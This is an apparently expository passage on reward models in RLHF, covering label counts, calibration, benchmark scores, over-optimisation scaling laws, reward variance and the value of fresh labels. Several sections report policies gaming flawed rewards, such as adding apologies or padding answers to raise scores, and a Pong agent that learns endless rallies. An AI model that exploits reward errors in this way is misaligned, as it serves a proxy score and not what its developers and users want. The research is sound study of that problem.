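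Anthropic's reward models were very well calibrated when trained only on helpfulness comparisons, but slightly underconfident when trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Shen and colleagues found that wrong labels can improve calibration. On one dataset, reversing 30% of the labels cut the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies from 0.183 to 0.086, because it pushed overconfident predictions towards 0.5.

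### What benchmark scores show about label count

The best reward models now exceed 95% on the original RewardBench, which leaves little room for improvement. The benchmark also contains unintended clues, such as differences in how correct and incorrect answers to its mathematics questions format their final results. Scores on it can also be a poor guide to training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top models, higher scores were associated with worse policies.

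*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder replacement with 1,865 prompts. In most categories, the reward model has to find the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The "ties" category tests calibration with questions that have several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Every correct answer should get a higher reward than every wrong one, and the correct answers should get similar rewards. The table shows a selection of the scores published with the benchmark in 2025. Newer language models have since appeared.

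| Model | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama, 8 billion parameters | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit, Qwen, 72 billion parameters | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 81.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen, 8 billion parameters | 78.4 | 79.9 | 50.0 | 77.0 | 72.9 |
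| First Skywork-Reward, Llama, 8 billion parameters | 73.1 | 69.9 | 42.5 | 62.8 | 74.1 |

The newer Skywork model based on Llama scored 11 points higher than the first version of the same size. It was trained on far more pairs, but they were also better curated, so the gain can't be attributed to quantity alone. The two newer 8-billion-parameter models differ by almost six points because they started from different language models.

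Malik and colleagues separated some of these effects by training their own reward models. Combining two preference datasets gave a better average score than either alone for every starting model. One dataset improved factuality, and the other improved safety and staying on topic. In mathematics, the starting model mattered most, and reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Developers usually stop after one pass through the data to avoid overfitting, but a second pass sometimes improved accuracy without any new labels. Eight of the 18 best combinations of starting model and data used two passes.

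## Does a reward model trained on fewer comparisons still train a good policy?

A reward model trained on fewer comparisons can still train a good policy, but policy training has to stop sooner. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, whether they score highly because they are good or because the reward model overrates them. Eventually true quality falls even as the score keeps rising, which researchers call over-optimisation. More comparisons postpone the decline, especially if they include the policy's current answers.

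### Rare errors become common

A reward model can be accurate on ordinary pairs and still overrate some answers, because the policy may produce those answers very rarely before it is trained. Suppose a reward model ranks all answers correctly, except that one answer in 1,000 is worthless and gets the highest score. Only 0.2% of random pairs contain such an answer, so the reward model's accuracy is at least 99.8%. If the software generates 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, it keeps a worthless one 1.6% of the time. With 1,000 answers, it does so 63% of the time. The opposite error does much less harm, because if the reward model gives one good answer in 1,000 a very low score, the software picks another good one.

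*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A policy trained on it can raise its score by adding an apology to any answer.

### A large reward model in place of people

Tracking true quality during training would require people to judge the policy's answers again and again as they change. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost with a simulated labeller:

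1. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labels 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scores higher.
2. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, train on up to 90,000 of these comparisons.
3. The researchers optimise a language model's answers against one of the small reward models. They use either reinforcement learning or best-of-n selection, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.
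4. The gold model scores the resulting answers.

They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d is 1.35 for 16 answers and 2.43 for 1,000.

If R(d) is the gain in gold reward over the original policy, two curves fit the results:

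best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The number α describes how much true reward the optimisation brings at first, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start, because its slope is infinite there.

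"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes β, the coefficient for how much answer quality drops under heavy optimization, mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping.

### The safe amount of optimisation

The best-of-n curve peaks at a distance of d = α/(2β), where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. The gain there is α²/(4β), so doubling β halves both the distance and the gain. The table shows this for invented values, with α = 1.

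| | β = 0.2 | β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Best distance d | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Number of answers to choose from | about 1,400 | about 12 |
| Best gain in true reward | 1.25 | 0.625 |

Because the distance d grows slowly with the number of answers n, halving d greatly reduces n. If a developer used the worse reward model to choose among 1,400 answers, the gain would be 2.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 2.5) = 0, so the chosen answers would be no better than the original policy's.

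Reinforcement learning can be even more sensitive to β. Its gain peaks at a distance of d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. With α = 1, raising β from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers the distance at the peak from 20 to 2.7 and the peak gain from 5.0 to 1.4.

A common safeguard is to subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy moves away from the original policy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early, and it didn't improve the gain in gold reward at any given distance from the original policy. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

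### How labels change the curve

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons used to train a reward model with 12 million parameters. More comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation. However, α and β changed less regularly with the number of comparisons than with the reward model's size, so the experiment gives no formula for the safe distance at a given number of comparisons.

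With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted the labels hardly better than chance, and the gold rewards after optimisation showed the same pattern. Above that threshold, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger models didn't need much less data to pass the threshold, although the researchers mention contradictory results from other experiments. Training four times on the same comparisons left the gold reward unchanged, while using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. Extra training therefore could not make up for the information missing from the small datasets.

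Two thousand comparisons is not a general minimum. Christiano's simulated robots learned well from 700. Aouad and colleagues started at 600, and their smooth curve fits the whole range closely, which makes a threshold at 2,000 unlikely. They used newer pretrained models, which may need fewer labels to get started.

Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, even if one had more parameters and the other more labels. They found weak evidence for this. If it is true, a developer could judge a small label budget by the held-out loss of the reward model trained with it.

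All these results use noise-free labels from a gold model. The small reward models also have the same architecture as the gold model and may share some of its errors, which would make over-optimisation look milder than it would be with human labellers. The experiment also cannot detect cases where labellers choose an answer that only appears to be what they want.

### Later tests

Aouad and colleagues worked out how much optimisation a label budget can support. Their full limit on the gain in true reward includes the KL divergence, K, as well as the number of comparisons, M:

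σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ and p are the same as in the previous section. Increasing K beyond the logarithm of pM brings no further guaranteed gain and risks over-optimisation, so they recommend that K should grow with that logarithm. For best-of-n selection, K is about ln n − 1, which means that n can grow in proportion to M. Twice as many comparisons would allow a developer to choose among twice as many answers.

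This rule describes growth and doesn't give a number for any particular project. The experiments covered best-of-n selection and reweighting existing answers, but not policy training. Aouad and colleagues name policy training and human preferences as the next things to test.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods such as direct preference optimisation, with GPT-4 judging quality. Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Ensembles help reduce over-optimisation with ordinary reward models, as the title of *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) indicates.

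*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses a language model as a judge to provide the reward. Policies trained with a specially trained judge reached higher peak ratings than those trained with an off-the-shelf judge of the same kind. But when the judges reasoned before answering, the policy from the trained judge rose to 803 and then fell to 501, below the off-the-shelf judge's policy, which was at 542 at that point. When the judges answered directly, the policy from the trained judge stayed ahead throughout and peaked at 961, compared with 476 for the other policy.

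A better reward model therefore helps only if the developer stops training the policy near its peak quality. The reward model's score usually keeps rising past that point, so the developer needs fresh human comparisons or another trusted test to find it.

Over-optimisation doesn't appear in every run. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps on questions with known answers. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so on balance the policy never gained from overrated answers. Over-optimisation might have appeared in a longer run.

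### Can a more accurate reward model train a worse policy?

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, trained three small language models to answer factual questions. They used reward models from different stages of training, with accuracies between 44% and 77%, to train policies for relevance, factuality and completeness. For each quality, the best policy came from a reward model of moderate accuracy. Chen and colleagues think the most accurate reward models had overfitted.

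The evidence for this paradox is weak. The reward models used to evaluate the finished policies were right 70%, 78% and 71% of the time, only about one percentage point more often than the best reward models in the experiment. Evaluation errors could easily hide a real advantage of training with a more accurate reward model. Chance could also produce the paradox, because each task has only one most accurate reward model. If 20 reward models were equally good for training policies, one of the other 19 would come first 95% of the time.

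Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a better reason why accuracy is not enough. Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks answers, while reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between their scores. In the simplest kind of policy, which has one adjustable number per answer, the push on answer y is

π(y) × [r(y) − r̄],

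where π(y) is the probability of the answer, r(y) is its reward and r̄ is the policy's average reward. If all the answers that the policy is likely to write get almost the same reward, the policy hardly changes.

Suppose a policy writes three answers equally often. One reward model ranks them correctly and gives them rewards of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Another gives them 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, so it gets one of the three pairs wrong. The push towards the best answer is 0.003 with the accurate model and 0.13 with the other, 40 times as much. Multiplying the accurate model's rewards by 40 would help in this example, but it would also scale up any very high or low rewards the model gives to other answers.

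Razin and colleagues define reward variance as the spread of rewards over the policy's own answers. They prove that as this variance shrinks, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum time ten times longer. They also prove, for the simple kind of policy above, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one. This requires the inaccurate model to give a clearly higher reward to one good answer that the policy sometimes writes.

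Reward variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may give clearly different scores to one language model's answers and nearly equal scores to another's, so no single reward model is best for training every policy.

The researchers tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with six different reward models. A larger reward model served as the true reward. Five of the six differed in how many of their training comparisons came from the policy's own answers; the rest came from a public dataset. The sixth ranked every answer correctly, but its scores were squeezed together. The table shows results for four of the six, with all rewards on the same scale.

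| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the policy's answers | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| Half from each source | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| Only the dataset's answers | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

The perfect reward model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass through the prompts correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The gain correlated most strongly, at 0.94, with an average of variance and accuracy.

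These correlations are based on six reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so their design partly explains the negative sign. They say that accuracy is not always negatively related to the gain. Accuracy also matters more in longer runs, where the true reward levelled off sooner with imperfect reward models and sometimes fell. When the team compared four public reward models, the least accurate had the highest variance, and training against it raised its own score most, but this did not lead to a higher true reward.

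Best-of-n selection uses only the ranking of responses, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. If researchers measure a saving in labels using best-of-n selection, that saving may therefore not carry over to reinforcement learning.

Low reward variance also wastes training when the reward is accurate. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the policy wrote eight answers to each question, and in 57% of cases all eight were right or all eight were wrong. The policy could not learn much from either of the two rewards tested in those cases. More preference comparisons would not have helped there, but questions of more suitable difficulty might have.

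### How well do benchmark scores predict policies?

Studies mostly find a weak link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports a weak positive correlation and finds that reward models of similar accuracy can produce policies of different quality. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* introduced the first benchmark that its designers checked against people's votes on the trained policies.

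Malik and colleagues found that reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 predicted best-of-n results well. The scores were also a useful signal for reinforcement learning, but the policy could turn out much worse if it and the reward model came from different families of language models, so picking the highest-scoring reward model is not a safe strategy. This fits Razin's argument that the right reward model depends on the policy, though a mismatch between families could also do harm for other reasons.

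The connection between benchmark rankings and policy performance looks even weaker for individual users' preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether the reward models that rank higher on three benchmarks also train better policies. The rank correlations are 0.03, 0.14 and 0.37, where 1 would mean the rankings match exactly. When the reward models are used for best-of-n selection instead, the correlations are 0.09, 0.09 and 0.26.

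Some reward models write out their reasons, and these can pick the better answer for a bad reason. A model that picks the right answer because it is longer still counts as accurate, but it will also reward the policy for padding. *R-Align* (2026) reports that accuracy only weakly predicted policy quality, while a score that also takes the reasons into account had a correlation of 0.95 with policy quality on one dataset.

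*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some reward model errors do no harm, although accuracy scores count every error against the model. An error's effect on training depends on where it occurs. For example, an error about an answer that the policy never writes has no effect. A developer with few labels for testing would do better to use them on the policy's own answers to its training prompts than on a general benchmark.

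### Labels have to keep up with the policy

Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all their comparisons at the start, then training the policy on the resulting reward model. In the table tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless, repetitive rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the goal because the early clips showed only what an untrained agent does. The labels were simulated and had no errors, so the failure came from when they were collected rather than from their quality.

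Collecting labels throughout training is not enough if the clips being compared show old behaviour. PEBBLE picks its clips from all of a robot's past experience. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran it on a simple task where an agent crosses a square to reach a goal. Whether clips were chosen at random or by ensemble disagreement, most came from places the current policy no longer visited. Labels for these clips could improve the reward model overall while giving the policy little guidance for its next step.

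QPA chooses clips at random from the ten most recent runs. It also trains the policy more often on recent experience and cuts each labelled pair into 20 shorter ones. With a simulated labeller and five runs per task, QPA clearly beat both PEBBLE and SURF on six movement tasks using the same number of comparisons, and it also did well on three robot-arm tasks. It needed only one reward model instead of three.

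Asking about recent behaviour accounts for only part of this gain. When the researchers added the three changes to PEBBLE one at a time, asking about recent behaviour helped, but the method also needed the extra training on recent experience. In a more direct test, they kept everything else the same and took 20% or 50% of the questions from the robot's whole history. Performance fell, so looking further back for informative clips wasted comparisons.

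Hu and colleagues use this to explain why disagreement sampling so often fails to beat random choice. The explanation is plausible for PEBBLE but poor for Christiano's experiments, where the clips came from the current policy under both rules. Acquisition functions that aim to improve behaviour instead of the reward model address the same problem, but need much more computation than picking recent clips.

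For language models, Razin's table shows the same effect. The reward model trained only on the public dataset was right about the dataset's answers 76% of the time and about the policy's answers 59% of the time. Reward models of this kind were poor teachers and tended to cause over-optimisation. (Fresh labels also did better in Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment.)

Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough idea of what fresh labels could be worth. If training covers the distance d in k rounds, each with a new reward model, the total gain is

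k × (d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

With α = 1, β = 0.25 and d = 20, one round gives a gain of 5.0 and four rounds give 12. But this assumes α and β stay the same in every round, so each new reward model has to be as good as the single one. If a developer splits a fixed label budget into four and β doubles as a result, the best possible gain from four rounds is 5.4, hardly more than the 5.0 from one round. Training each reward model on all the labels so far would reduce this loss. Gao and colleagues did not test the formula over multiple rounds.

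### More prompts are not more labels

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, conclude that RLHF benefits much less from additional data than pretraining does. Their evidence for policies concerns the number of prompts, not the number of preference labels. They trained a 9-billion-parameter language model on more than 200,000 prompts they had collected, using a fixed reward model. The reward rose steadily, but scores on mathematics and coding tests improved quickly at first and then hardly at all. Training the policy on more prompts does not correct the reward model's errors.

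Using 11,000 mathematics questions, Hou and colleagues varied the number of questions in the reward model's training data and the number of solutions to each. Increasing either improved best-of-n selection, and for a given amount of data, new questions helped more than new solutions to old questions. The labels were judgments of whether solutions were right or wrong, not preferences, and the researchers did not train policies with the reward models.

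Their other results suggest that policy training would have captured only part of the improvement. Replacing a 9-billion-parameter reward model with one of 32 billion parameters raised the policy's average score on five tests from 52.3 to 53.5 with four answers per prompt, and from 53.0 to 53.6 with 16. The gains from policy training were much smaller than those from best-of-n selection. On a test of general chat, the smaller reward model trained the better policy. Larger policies also gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the improvement on reasoning tests fell from 4.4 percentage points for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9 for one with 200 billion.

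Training on more prompts can make a policy worse. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a method for selecting training prompts produced worse policies when the share of newly collected prompts rose from 10% to 20% or 50%. The paper's explanation is that good prompts are scarce.

The language model that Banerjee and colleagues trained kept improving as the number of human comparisons rose from 769 to 10,000. In Aouad's experiments, the peak reward was still rising at 300,000 comparisons.
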